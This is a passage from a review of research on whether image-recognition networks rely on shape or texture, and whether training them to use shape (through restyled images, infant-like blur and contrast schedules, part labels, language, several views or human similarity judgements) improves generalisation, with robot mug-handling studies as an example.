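These results don't contradict the finding that ImageNet networks often follow texture in cue-conflict images, because Ritter and colleagues compared shape only with colour. The two tuning forks also share their local contours and probably much of their surface texture, so a network could match them without representing their global shape.

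### Is the human preference built in or learned?

Experiments with toddlers support the view that the preference for naming objects by shape is learned. Seven weeks of play with four kinds of object changed how toddlers applied new names to other objects, and toddlers whose training names went with colours or textures learned to use those features instead. Smith and colleagues conclude that children may not need built-in constraints to work out what a new name refers to. Feinman and Lake show that simple neural networks can acquire a preference for shape from examples alone.

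Malhotra and colleagues put more emphasis on constraints. Adults kept to shape for 300 pictures although another cue predicted the category better, whereas a network with a learned shape bias soon switched. The researchers accept that the adults may have learned their preference early in life, but in their view the networks fail to reproduce how firmly people keep to it. Limits on memory could help explain this persistence without any built-in preference for shape, because they make some other cues too hard to learn.

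Part of the disagreement may come from confusing the ability to perceive shape with the habit of naming objects by shape. Smith and colleagues trained the habit, and they leave open whether it builds on an existing ability to represent shape or helps create one. According to *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model*, infants already perceive global shape, and a model of the object's skeleton best describes how they do so. The skeleton is the set of lines that run through the middle of an object's parts and show how they connect. If infants can perceive global shape before they know many names, learning names could teach them when to use an ability they already have.

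Even the ability to perceive shape might come from seeing the same scene from different viewpoints. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* describes networks that learned from sequences of such views, together with information about how the viewer was moving. Without further training, they matched the accuracy of 350 people at judging three-dimensional shape.

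## Training experiments with altered images, and their effect on generalisation

To study whether using shape more helps a network generalise, experimenters can train the same design twice, once on ordinary photographs and once on altered ones. A large difference between the two networks must come from the training, but not necessarily from shape. Suppose a network trained on mug photographs repainted in many styles recognises mugs better in the rain. It may have learned to use the handle, which rain leaves intact, or to cope with mugs that vary in appearance. In the second case, its greater use of shape would be a side effect.

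### Restyled photographs

After finding that ResNet-50 usually followed texture in cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues tried to reverse the preference. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Their program adjusted each filter's responses to the photograph to have the same average and spread as its responses to the painting. A mug in these images roughly keeps its outline and handle, but its surface turns into brushstrokes unrelated to its category. The team had made the cue-conflict images with a different program, so a network couldn't do well on them just by getting used to one program's output.

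Training on the restyled images alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The restyled images were also hard to classify from small patterns. A BagNet limited to 9×9-pixel windows included the right label in its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of restyled ones. For ResNet-50, the figures were 93% and 79%.

The group then measured three kinds of generalisation. Ordinary accuracy is an in-distribution test for networks trained on photographs. Object detection (finding objects in a photograph and drawing a box around each) tests whether the learned features transfer to a new task. The corruption test is out-of-distribution and covers 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage.

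| Training images for ResNet-50 | Ordinary accuracy | Object detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Restyled images only | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then photographs | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that representing objects by shape has advantages because noise and snow disturb textures more than shapes. Yet the network with a shape bias of 81% did no better than the ordinary one at detection or on corrupted images overall. This is partly because it had low accuracy on clear photographs, and a network that fails on those will also fail on damaged ones. It made fewer errors than the ordinary network under noise but more under most kinds of blur, even though moderate blur leaves a mug's outline easier to see than its speckles. The researchers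 suggest that the paintings contained too much fine detail and that the network had learned to rely on sharp edges.

Only the networks that trained on both sets improved at detection and on corrupted images overall. They had twice as many images to learn from, in two very different styles, so the gains could have come from that variety.

### Separating shape from variety

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested that alternative. They separated restyling into its components and trained a small ResNet on each, using 20 ImageNet categories that included teapots. One image set contained only edge maps, white lines on black that show an object's contours but not its surface. Another contained edge maps restyled with paintings. A third blended these restyled edge maps equally with the original photographs,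 restoring the natural textures.

Every network's final training images included ordinary photographs, and all the networks reached about 87% accuracy on new ones. Differences in their performance on corrupted images therefore can't come from differences in accuracy on ordinary ones. The shape-bias column below gives the usual ratio, calculated from counts of the networks' answers on 100 conflict images.

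| Training images, besides photographs | Names the shape | Names the texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then restyled photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

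Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias by the number of shape answers. By this measure, the edge-map network used shape more than the restyled-photograph network, yet it was 16 points worse on corrupted images. The usual ratio reverses the networks' order on shape bias because the restyled-photograph network almost never named a texture. A shuffling test supports the researchers' ranking. They took photographs that all the networks recognised, cut each into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the tiles. Accuracy fell to 28% for the edge-map network and 36% for the restyled-photograph network.

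Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of measure. Edge maps greatly raised shape bias by either measure but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The blended images gave the best accuracy on corrupted images with the smallest increase in shape bias. All four networks trained with style transfer scored above 71%, and the two trained without it scored below 65%.

The researchers' explanation is that style transfer works as strong data augmentation, which means varying training images so that a network learns to ignore the variation. It seems to work best when the images still look fairly natural. Accuracy on corrupted images fell as the researchers moved the proportions of the blend towards either extreme. Taking styles from other training photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. The pattern held with 200 categories, where adding edge maps to restyled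 photographs raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

These experiments are strong evidence that getting a network to name more shapes isn't enough to make it robust to corruption, and that robustness can rise for other reasons. Some uses of shape could still help. Training on edge maps encourages a network to look for thin contours, which may be an especially fragile way to use shape because blur weakens contours and noise can resemble them. None of the training sets specifically taught how parts fit together, and training on restyled images barely changes the configural shape score. The researchers also leave open whether shape helps with other kinds of generalisation.

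A further experiment suggests that ordinary networks already have useful features but give them too little weight. Mummadi and colleagues froze the filters of a network trained only on photographs and retrained just the settings that rescale and shift each filter's responses. Retraining on blurred images raised accuracy under blur from 43% to 77%. Retraining on restyled images instead raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The blur result doesn't show generalisation to unfamiliar corruptions, because the network was retrained on the same kind of corruption it was tested on.

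### Milder alterations and their cost

Restyling changes a photograph drastically. Hermann and colleagues asked whether milder changes, closer to what people see in daily life, would also shift the bias. They first showed that the design of convolutional networks doesn't prevent such a shift. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name a large letter made of small letters at least as accurately as they learned to name the small ones.

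Random cropping, a standard step in ImageNet training, was one source of texture bias. It cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a mug may show plenty of glaze but no handle and little of the outline, so shape becomes a less reliable cue during training. Always using the centre of the photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, though ordinary accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

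Hermann and colleagues then added several changes one after another. For out-of-distribution generalisation, they tested the networks on drawings of the ImageNet categories.

| Change to training (cumulative) | Shape bias | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
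| No piece smaller than 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape bias more than tripled, and accuracy on drawings rose by eight points. But most of the gain on drawings came from the first change, which raised shape bias by only six points. The last two changes raised shape bias by more than 13 points without improving accuracy on drawings. Distorted colours may have helped directly, since a network that has learned not to depend on colour should do better on drawings with little colour. The same training can therefore improve both measures, but these results are poor evidence that the increase in shape bias caused the gain in accuracy.

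The alterations to the images also affected shape bias more than the training objective did. A network trained without labels, by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained with labels and the same alterations had a shape bias of 40.4%.

### A schedule modelled on infant vision

In the experiments so far, the mixture of images hardly changed during a given stage of training. Human vision develops gradually, and newborns see the world blurred, in weak colour and with little contrast. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned this development into a training schedule. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and fitted a curve to each ability. Their program gives the network an age, alters each training image to match,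 and raises the age with every pass through the collection. It makes three alterations:

1. **Blur** follows visual acuity. The width of the blur in pixels is σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x), where w is the width of the image and x is acuity. For an image 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 at an acuity of 20/600 and 0.3 at normal adult acuity (20/20).
2. **Contrast** works on the waves of light and dark, from coarse to fine, that together make up an image. The program deletes every wave whose power is below T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1). P is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is age in months. With β at 0.0001, a network with no contrast sensitivity loses every wave weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest. The threshold falls as C rises, and falls faster once t exceeds λ.
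3. **Colour** is a blend of the greyscale image and the full-colour one, with the share of colour rising from 0% to 100%.

Lu and colleagues tried different settings on a small collection of images and kept three. The age increases by one month per pass in the shape version, two in the balanced version and four in the performance version, so the shape version trains longest on low-quality images. They then trained ResNet-50s on 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories and tested them on full-quality images.

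The control network, which trained on clear images throughout, had a shape bias of 0.34. The shape version, tuned to favour shape over ordinary accuracy, reached 0.90, about the same as four-year-old children. The balanced version had a shape bias of 0.83, but its in-distribution accuracy was 4.3 percentage points below the control's 63.0%. The performance version had a shape bias of 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the control, at 65.0%, so a higher shape bias doesn't always reduce accuracy. These shape-bias figures are medians over the 16 shape categories, so they are only roughly comparable with figures from other studies. The schedule also raised shape bias on ImageNet and in eight other network designs, with no new search for settings.

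Contrast had the largest effect on shape bias. In networks that experienced only one kind of development, contrast raised it to 0.73 and blur only to 0.41. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each alteration leaves in the image. Blur removes fine detail but keeps faint, coarse patterns that carry little information about shape, while the contrast threshold keeps mainly the strong waves that carry an object's overall structure.

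#### Results on damaged and disguised images

To test out-of-distribution generalisation, Lu and colleagues damaged images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. At high strengths, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as the control under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under pixelation, compression and similar faults. As blur increased, its accuracy on objects and faces fell about as gradually as people's did.

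They also tested adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, the control was right 11% of the time and the balanced version 39%. Even this attack was very weak, changing each pixel by at most a thousandth of the full brightness range. Networks trained on adversarial images resisted such attacks well. But under noise that turns random pixels black or white, they were about half as accurate as the balanced version, and they took more than four times as long to train.

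In another test, parts of a scene such as a forest or a city formed the outline of one of 16 hidden shapes, including a mug and a teapot. The shape version, this time trained on ImageNet, identified 36% of the shapes, compared with 9% for the control and 14% for a ResNet-50 trained on restyled images. Training on restyled images also produces a high shape bias, so this result is better evidence than the conflict test that the schedule taught the network something about global shape. The best vision-language model scored 21%, but these models were told to give a single ImageNet label and weren't told that the image contained a hidden shape, so a model that named the scene may still have recognised the shape.

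### Is shape the reason?

The objection of Mummadi and colleagues also applies to the infant schedule, because it exposes the network to objects at many levels of blur, contrast and colour. To test whether this variety alone was responsible, Lu and colleagues trained networks with the same alterations in random order. From a simulated age of 20 months onwards, these networks had a clearly lower shape bias than those that followed the natural order, so the order of the images affects shape bias.

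That control doesn't show what causes the robustness, because the researchers compared the two orders only on conflict images. If networks trained in random order classified images with added noise or snow just as accurately despite their lower shape bias, variety would be the better explanation. If they were much less accurate, shape would be a more likely explanation, though the natural order might also improve other features.

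Two further findings fit the idea that shape bias causes the robustness. Robustness generally rose from the performance version to the balanced version and again to the shape version, as did shape bias. Contrast development also contributed most to both. But robustness and shape bias could instead share a common cause. Noise adds many faint waves to an image, and a network trained for a long time on images without them may give them little weight. That would protect it from noise whether or not it had learned the shapes of objects.

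A similar doubt affects the shape-bias scores. Kim and colleagues found that, on the original conflict images, training on adversarial images raised the preference for shape more than training designed to encourage shape did. On their own test, which shows contours and textures separately, adversarial training made no significant difference, while the shape-focused training had the expected effect. Reduced sensitivity to fine patterns could likewise explain part of the infant schedule's high scores, but given the test with hidden shapes, it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

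*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* applies a related schedule to networks that learn from unlabelled videos. The images change from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and the frames stay in their natural order. Its tests include corrupted images, cue conflict and silhouettes, so it too examines both shape and robustness.

### Blurred copies, event cameras and wider pooling

Other training methods try to make networks use shape without a schedule. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) penalised a small ResNet when its early layers responded differently to a photograph and its blurred copy. Average accuracy on corrupted versions of the small CIFAR-10 photographs rose only from 68.3% to 68.6%. It rose by about two points under blur and fell by about two under noise, as might happen if the network had simply adapted to blur. A second method, which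 encouraged similar internal activity for images of the same category, raised accuracy by 0.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 on unaltered ones, so the network improved slightly overall, with no particular gain in robustness. Ranabhat and colleagues didn't measure shape bias, so the link to shape remains their hypothesis.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and therefore responds strongly to edges. They trained one network on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. They then trained a second network on the ordinary photographs, using both the photographs' labels and the first network's scores. This distillation raised shape bias from 0.21 to 0.38 and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 73.9% to 69.7%.

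Kihara and colleagues compared this method with five others on the same ResNet-34 design. The table gives changes from ordinary training, in percentage points. The drawings and the fine noise are out-of-distribution tests. The last column measures transfer by the average accuracy of linear probes trained on 19 new image datasets.

| Training | Drawings | Resistance to fine noise | Transfer to new tasks |
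|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from event-camera data | +4.4 | +17.4 | +1.6 |
| Distillation from edge maps | +4.2 | −5.9 | +0.2 |
| Distillation from imitation event data | −3.2 | +18.9 | −5.4 |
| Adversarial images | −2.4 | +28.1 | −1.8 |
| Added noise | +1.7 | +13.4 | −0.8 |
| Restyled and ordinary photographs | +7.1 | +19.3 | −0.9 |

These benefits did not tend to appear together, which is evidence against greater use of shape being their common cause. Edge maps helped with drawings but made noise more harmful, while adversarial training did the reverse. Restyling helped most with drawings but slightly reduced transfer. Only training on event-camera data improved results on drawings, noise and transfer, and its benefits were smaller in larger networks. The network trained this way also coped better than the control with heavy compression, but worse with heavy pixelation, which would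 turn the smooth curve of a mug's handle into a staircase. Kihara and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on continuous edges.

Researchers can also alter the network instead of the images. Many convolutional networks contain pooling steps, which keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) spread out the positions that each pooling step compares, so that it covers a wider area. They left the filters unchanged and trained only a new final layer on each of six small image collections. They tested on held-out images from the same collections, so the results measure in-distribution accuracy on new tasks.

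Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on traffic signs and 0.5 on silhouettes, but fell by 0.9 on sketches and 12.8 on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues attribute the loss on dogs to a stronger shape bias, since breeds often differ in their coats. But they inferred this bias from the results without measuring it, and the change may also have disrupted filters trained with the original pooling. A network from earlier work, trained from the start with more widely spaced filters, gives clearer evidence of a trade-off. It gained 3.1 points on sketches and 2.1 on silhouettes, but lost 26.5 on dogs.

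## Training experiments with parts, language, several views and human judgements

Repainting or blurring photographs makes a mug's glaze a less reliable guide to its label, but it gives the network no information about handles. Researchers can supply that information, for example by outlining the handle in every training image. If the network then does better on new images, it may have learned the handle, or it may have benefited from more detailed labels, whatever they described. The most informative control is therefore a network trained with extra information about something other than the shared feature.

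### Labelling the parts

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a network that finds an object's parts before classifying the object. The first stage labels each pixel as background or as a particular part. The second stage, a tiny classifier, receives this map of parts but not the photograph. The training loss is (1 − c) × L(category) + c × L(parts), where c sets how much the part labels count. The main experiments trained the network on about 20,000 photographs in 11 broad categories, such as birds.

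The group trained two versions of this part-based network and a ResNet-50 of about the same size on ordinary photographs, ten times each. On corrupted images, accuracy was 82.3% for the ResNet-50 and 85.5% and 85.8% for the part-based versions. On objects pasted onto backgrounds from other categories, it was 58.6% for the ResNet-50 and 65.1% for both part-based versions. On restyled images, it was 40.6% for the ResNet-50 and 44.7% and 45.7% for the part-based versions. On unaltered photographs, the part-based versions were only about one point more accurate.

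Greater use of shape doesn't seem to explain the gain on corrupted images. The training settings that gave the best result on restyled images (45.7%) gave only 82.0% on corrupted ones, no better than the ResNet-50.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested what the part labels contributed by training more networks on adversarial images, some without any outlines and some with outlines of whole objects. The attack in the last column changes each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range.

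| Design and training labels | Unaltered photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, category only | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Two stages, category only | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Two stages, category and whole-object outlines | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Two stages, category and part outlines | 85.6% | 39.4% |

Accuracy on unaltered photographs rose by 10.9 points in total. The two-stage design accounts for 2.2 points, whole-object outlines for 6.6 and the division into parts for only 2.1, so most of the benefit of the outlines came from showing the network the object's location and overall shape. Accuracy under attack hardly differed between the two-stage networks. The researchers also used another training method, which let them compare networks with about 91% accuracy on unaltered photographs. In that comparison, the part-based versions were much more accurate under attack than the ResNet-50 (19.8%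 and 24.1%, against 7.7%), but there was no whole-object control.

Even the 2.1 points may not come from shared parts. Each part label belongs to one category, so a network that labels a region as a bird's head has already classified the object as a bird. In a set of mugs and jugs, "mug handle" and "jug handle" would be separate labels, and the network would need some other cue to choose between them.

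The classifier also didn't need the positions of the parts. When the researchers averaged each part's map over the whole picture, leaving only the amount of each part, accuracy was 83.9%, the same as with a coarse 4 by 4 map. A classifier that receives only these amounts can't use the position of a handle to tell a cup from a pail. Some recognition programs from before the rise of deep networks did use position. One of them, described in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022), added a score for the layout of the parts to the scores of its part detectors.

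*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended part labels to all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 100 photographs per category. A network trained on these outlines then marked the parts in the remaining training photographs. The researchers used the labels to train a ResNet-50 to name objects and, through small extra layers, to mark their parts. They removed these layers after training, so the finished network was no larger than its control.

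The gains were much smaller than in the earlier study. With adversarial training, part labels raised accuracy from 67.1% to 67.8% on unaltered photographs and from 34.9% to 36.4% on corrupted ones. Average accuracy under three kinds of attack rose from 21.6% to 23.2%. Whole-object outlines gave about half the gain on unaltered photographs and under attack. With ordinary training, part labels raised average accuracy on four out-of-distribution collections only from 23.3% to 23.6% and did not improve accuracy on drawings.

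The gains may be small because ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs already provide much of what the outlines add to a collection of 20,000. Another possible reason is that the finished ResNet-50 was free to ignore the parts, but this is less likely because Li and colleagues also tested a two-stage network whose classifier saw only the part map, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 67.3%.

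Finer labels may help even if they don't describe shared parts. *Feature Averaging* (2024) reports, from both theory and experiments, that more detailed labels improve resistance to attack, and it treats part labels as one example. Together with the whole-object controls, this suggests that much of the benefit in these studies comes from richer supervision.

### Robots that handle new mugs

Hanging a mug on a rack tests more directly whether a handle feature carries over to new mugs. A robot has to fit the handle's opening over a peg, and recognising the glaze doesn't help it find that opening.

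Manuelli, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *kPAM*, trained a network to find three points on any mug: the centres of the top, bottom and handle. People marked the points on three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes, and a program transferred the marks to every camera image of each scene. Marking both mugs and shoes took under four hours in total and produced more than 100,000 labelled images. The training set included only 21 mugs, all of standard size.

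When the robot sees a new mug, the network locates the three points and a planning program looks for a movement T that satisfies

‖T p(handle) − p(peg)‖ = 0,

which means that the movement brings the handle's centre to the peg. The program also keeps the top and bottom as close as possible to their intended positions. Copying the final position and orientation of one reference mug would not be enough, because the handle of a smaller mug would miss the peg.

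The robot tried five times to hang each of 30 new mugs on a peg. It succeeded every time with the 25 regular mugs and half the time with the five small ones, whose handles were less than 2 cm high or wide. Errors of 0.5 to 1 cm were enough to miss the peg, and the gripper often shifted the mug as it closed. In a separate task, the robot placed one child's mug upside down after seeing it from a side where the handle was hidden. Manuelli and colleagues note that the mug's top and bottom were very hard to tell apart from that side.

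These results are strong evidence that a network can learn a handle feature from a few mugs and find it on others of similar size. But people had marked the handles for it, so the experiment can't show whether a network would learn the feature without such help.

#### Finding the handle without handle labels

In *Neural Descriptor Fields*, Simeonov, Du and colleagues (2021) trained a network without handle labels. The network receives a point cloud, a set of points that depth cameras have measured on an object's surface, and learns to predict whether a given position in space lies inside the object. The researchers expected this task to make the network represent how far a position is from the handle, the rim and other features.

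They use the network's internal activity for a position x as a description of that position, written f(x | P), where P is the object's point cloud. Suppose a person picks a point a on the handle of one mug, with point cloud A. To find the matching point on a new mug B, the program searches for the position x that minimises

‖f(a | A) − f(x | B)‖.

On new mugs, the best match fell on the handle. To match orientation as well as position, the program compares a cluster of points near the gripper or the rack.

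The robot saw ten demonstrations of picking up a mug by the rim and hanging it by the handle. In simulation, it then completed the task with 88% of new upright mugs, compared with 45% for an earlier method that matched points in flat images. When the mugs lay in arbitrary positions, it succeeded with 58%, compared with 17% for the earlier method. Its success with upright mugs rose from 46% after one demonstration to 70% after five and 88% after ten.

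The most useful control was an untrained network of the same design. The design guarantees that the descriptions turn with the mug, so the control had this advantage too. Given the same demonstrations, it grasped 42% of the mugs but hung none of them. The trained network therefore needed what it had learned from reconstructing shapes in order to use the handle. This agrees with the theory that a network has to learn about handles to reproduce the whole object.

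*Local Neural Descriptor Fields* (2023) adapts the method to describe only the geometry near each point. The aim is to transfer a task to categories absent from the demonstrations. For example, a robot could use what it learned about mug handles to pick up a jug.

#### Where the work stands in 2026

Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, trained a robot to grasp mugs by the handle. A program shifts and rotates each overhead depth image to centre the mug and point its handle left. The network can then learn one grasping movement for every handle direction, and the program rotates the movement back before the robot carries it out. In training, the robot earns a reward for placing its two fingertips on opposite sides of the handle. The score is −u·v, where u and v are arrows of length one from the handle's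 centre to the fingertips, and it is highest when the fingertips are exactly opposite. The reward also depends on how close the fingertips are.

With new mugs in simulation, the robot succeeded in 93% of trials when the mugs were upright and 94% when they were upside down. With five real mugs, it succeeded in 80% of 20 trials. A network that learned by imitation from the unrotated images succeeded in only 36% and 34% of the simulated trials, though its training method differed as well as its images. When Qiu and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, performance fell most without the rotation or the fingertip reward. Both depend on the handle's location, which the simulator or a separate program supplies, so the network didn't have to discover that the handle was important.

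In *HeteroGenManip* (2026), a robot shown 25 demonstrations with a single mug placed that mug correctly in 13 of 15 trials and two new mugs in 12 of 15. Two comparison methods succeeded in only 4 and 6 of 15 trials with the new mugs, but they also succeeded in only 6 and 7 of 15 with the familiar mug, so most of their difficulty wasn't due to the mugs being new.

The same is true of FUNCTO, a method that *AffordGen* (2026) uses for comparison. FUNCTO hung the demonstration mug in 7 of 27 trials (26%) and five new mugs in 41 of 135 (30%). Hanging mugs is also one of the tasks in *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robots.

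These systems show that a handle feature can carry over from a few mugs to many. They provide less evidence about whether a network would learn the handle when it could rely on the glaze, which is an easier cue. Simeonov's and Qiu's networks could not use the glaze because they work from depth measurements, which contain no surface pattern. The experiments also took it as given that the object was a mug, and did not test whether finding its handle helps a network name it.

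### Adding descriptions in words

A written description of a mug would probably mention its handle. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested whether language can improve networks that otherwise learn only from labelled photographs. Their explicit method uses one description per category. A language model, whose own training is complete, turns each description into a list of numbers. For a batch of N photographs, the program calculates how similar the image network's responses are for every pair, and how similar the descriptions of their categories are. It then adds a penalty for any mismatch:

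L = (1/N²) ‖S(images) − S(descriptions)‖²,

where each S is a table of pairwise similarities. If the descriptions of mugs and jugs are alike, the penalty makes the network represent mugs and jugs more alike.

The implicit method uses no descriptions. It passes the image network's output through a fixed piece of a language model before classification.

| Test | No language | Explicit method | Implicit method |
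|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, in-distribution | 77.0% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| TinyImageNet, in-distribution | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Artistic versions of objects | 10.6% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Land birds shown on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Water birds shown on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Most of these collections are small. TinyImageNet, which was used to train the networks in the test with artistic versions, has 200 categories and images 64 pixels wide. On full-size images from 100 ImageNet categories, the explicit method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.5% to 80.6%, but a vision transformer's only from 54.8% to 56.2%. The gains might shrink further on all of ImageNet, as the gains from part labels did.

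Both methods made networks follow shape more often on cue-conflict images. But the explicit method gives the network only a measure of how similar mugs and jugs are. It doesn't link that similarity to the handle or show where the handle is, so the network could reduce the penalty using any cue that identifies the two categories, including glaze. Researchers could test whether the content of the descriptions matters by shuffling them between categories and seeing whether the gains disappear.

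The implicit method is further evidence that such gains don't require information about handles. It did best with water birds on land, although the network received no description of birds or anything else. It also added trainable layers and used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so some of its effects may have little to do with language. Even the best result with water birds on land was 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the networks still mostly followed the background.

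### Seeing the same object from several sides

A handle looks like a loop from one side and a narrow strip from the front. Labels on separate photographs don't indicate that two such views can show the same mug. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* (O’Connell, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks could match different views of the same object. Each trial showed a picture of an object and two further pictures, one of the same object from another viewpoint and one of a different object in the same category. Two hundred people judged which of the two showed the same object. The researchers took a network's choice to be the picture that produced internal activity more similar to that produced by the first picture.

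The team also trained three network designs on computer models of 30,565 objects in 13 categories, with 50 views of each object. They then tested the networks on new objects from those categories, in a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Who or what did the matching | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 89% |
| Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet | 70% |
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 71% |
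| ResNet-50s trained on restyled images | 68% |
| Light field network, several views | 93% |
| Convolutional network, several views | 86% |
| Autoencoder, several views | 78% |
| The same three designs, single views | below 60% |

Training that connected different views of an object helped with this task, but training on restyled images didn't, even though it greatly raises shape bias. The single-view versions of the light field network and the autoencoder had to reproduce the view they received, while the several-view versions had to produce another view of the same object. The objects were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from having to connect the views.

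The picture-producing networks also received the camera's position for the new view, which is a form of extra supervision. The convolutional network came close to people's accuracy without this information, and it learned only to give two views of one object similar internal activity.

This task measures sensitivity to an object's exact shape, not knowledge of what members of its category have in common. With two mugs to choose from, knowing that mugs have handles wouldn't help, because both would have one. Recognising a handle from unfamiliar directions might still depend on the same ability.

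The ability didn't carry over well to new categories. O'Connell and colleagues retrained the networks without cars, planes or chairs, and accuracy on the missing category fell markedly each time. On unfamiliar abstract shapes, the best network scored 64% and people 65%, but the network's errors matched people's no better than chance. The researchers suggest that a larger and more varied set of objects might reduce these differences. The networks in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) matched people's accuracy, which supports that suggestion, though they too received extra information.

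### Training on people's judgements of similarity

People's judgements of which things belong together can also provide information about shared features. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the others. A team led by Lukas Muttenthaler used such judgements to retrain image networks and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Two members of the team describe the work in Lampinen and Greff (2025), *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. In one example, the pictures show a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most networks pick the cat because of superficial features such as texture and background colour.

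Psychologists had already collected millions of these judgements, but for only a few thousand images. Powerful networks that trained directly on so few images soon overfitted to them and lost earlier skills. The team therefore worked in three steps:

1. They took SigLIP-SO400M, a large network trained on pictures with captions, froze its weights and trained a small added layer to reproduce people's choices.
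2. They used this "teacher" to make millions of similar choices about a million other images.
3. They trained other networks, the "students", on the teacher's choices.

The student networks matched human judgements much more often on several tests of similarity. They also generalised better when learning a new category from a single image and when the test images were of a different kind from the training images. The networks' internal activity became more similar for pictures of two dogs and less similar for pictures of an owl and a truck.

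The students may have made these gains without learning shared shape features, because people also group things by other properties, such as size and material. Lampinen and Greff note, for example, that a car and an aeroplane are both large vehicles made mainly of metal.

Some of the improvement may also have come from the teacher's original SigLIP network rather than from people's judgements. Another SigLIP network was among the best at naming animals in visual anagrams, so the students could have learned something about part arrangement from the original network. Training the same students on choices made by SigLIP without the added layer would show how much of the improvement came from people's judgements.

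## Comparisons across many models: does more use of shape go with better generalisation?

Training experiments usually compare a few networks that differ in one respect. Researchers can also take dozens of trained networks and check whether those that use shape more do better on unfamiliar images. This approach covers far more designs and training methods, but the networks often differ in many ways.

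### What a correlation across networks can show

Researchers score each network on its use of shape and on a measure of generalisation, such as accuracy on noisy photographs, then calculate the correlation between the two scores. If using shape features such as a mug's handle makes a network robust to noise, the correlation should be high, but a third factor that raises both scores could also produce a high correlation.

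The most obvious candidate is the amount of training data. A training set of billions of pictures probably includes mugs in drawings, in poor light and in photos from bad cameras, so a network trained on it may cope with noise whether or not it uses the handle. Training-set size was also the best predictor of accuracy on fragmented outlines, so more data could easily raise a shape score too.

If researchers know how strongly each score correlates with the amount of data, they can estimate what remains once data is taken into account:

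r(shape, robustness, given data) = [r(shape, robustness) − r(shape, data) × r(robustness, data)] / √[(1 − r(shape, data)²)(1 − r(robustness, data)²)]

Suppose use of shape and robustness have a correlation of 0.81, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the amount of data. The partial correlation between use of shape and robustness, controlling for the amount of data, then has a numerator of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so data explains the whole relationship. If the correlations with data are only 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.32/0.51, or 0.63, and much of the relationship remains. A more direct way to control for data is to compare networks with the same design and training data.

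### What large training sets had changed by 2021

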